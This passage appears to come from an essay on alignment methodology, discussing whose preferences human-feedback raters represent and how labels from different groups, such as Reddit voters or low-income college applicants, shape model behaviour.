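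Developers often mix these roles. InstructGPT's researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences, but Coyne notes that they also asked applicants how well they could recognize speech that was sensitive for different groups. Instructions to choose the "helpful, truthful, and harmless" answer don't specify whether raters should apply the company's standards, their community's or their own. This confusion may cause some of the disagreement between raters.

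Coyne recommends a separate process for each kind of question. The developer's taste can settle the model's tone, people with relevant knowledge can check facts, a representative sample can judge what is offensive, and the public can decide how the model should handle political controversies. Someone still has to decide how much each process counts when they conflict, such as when a true answer is offensive. Coyne acknowledges this and replies that any single reward already includes such a decision implicitly.

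Paid raters with detailed guidelines are well placed to stand in for a developer. Votes from Arena or Reddit are evidence of what those sites' users like, but they are a weak basis for giving the public a say. Nobody chose the voters to represent anyone else, and Reddit's voters didn't know they were helping to train a model.

A developer who only wants to satisfy people still has to decide which people. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' example, a college-admissions chatbot learned to mention the Pell Grant less often. That is the right behavior if the company wants to satisfy its average customer. If it wants to satisfy everyone applying to college, the labels came from the wrong mix of people, and the company would need to give low-income students' labels more weight or collect more of them.
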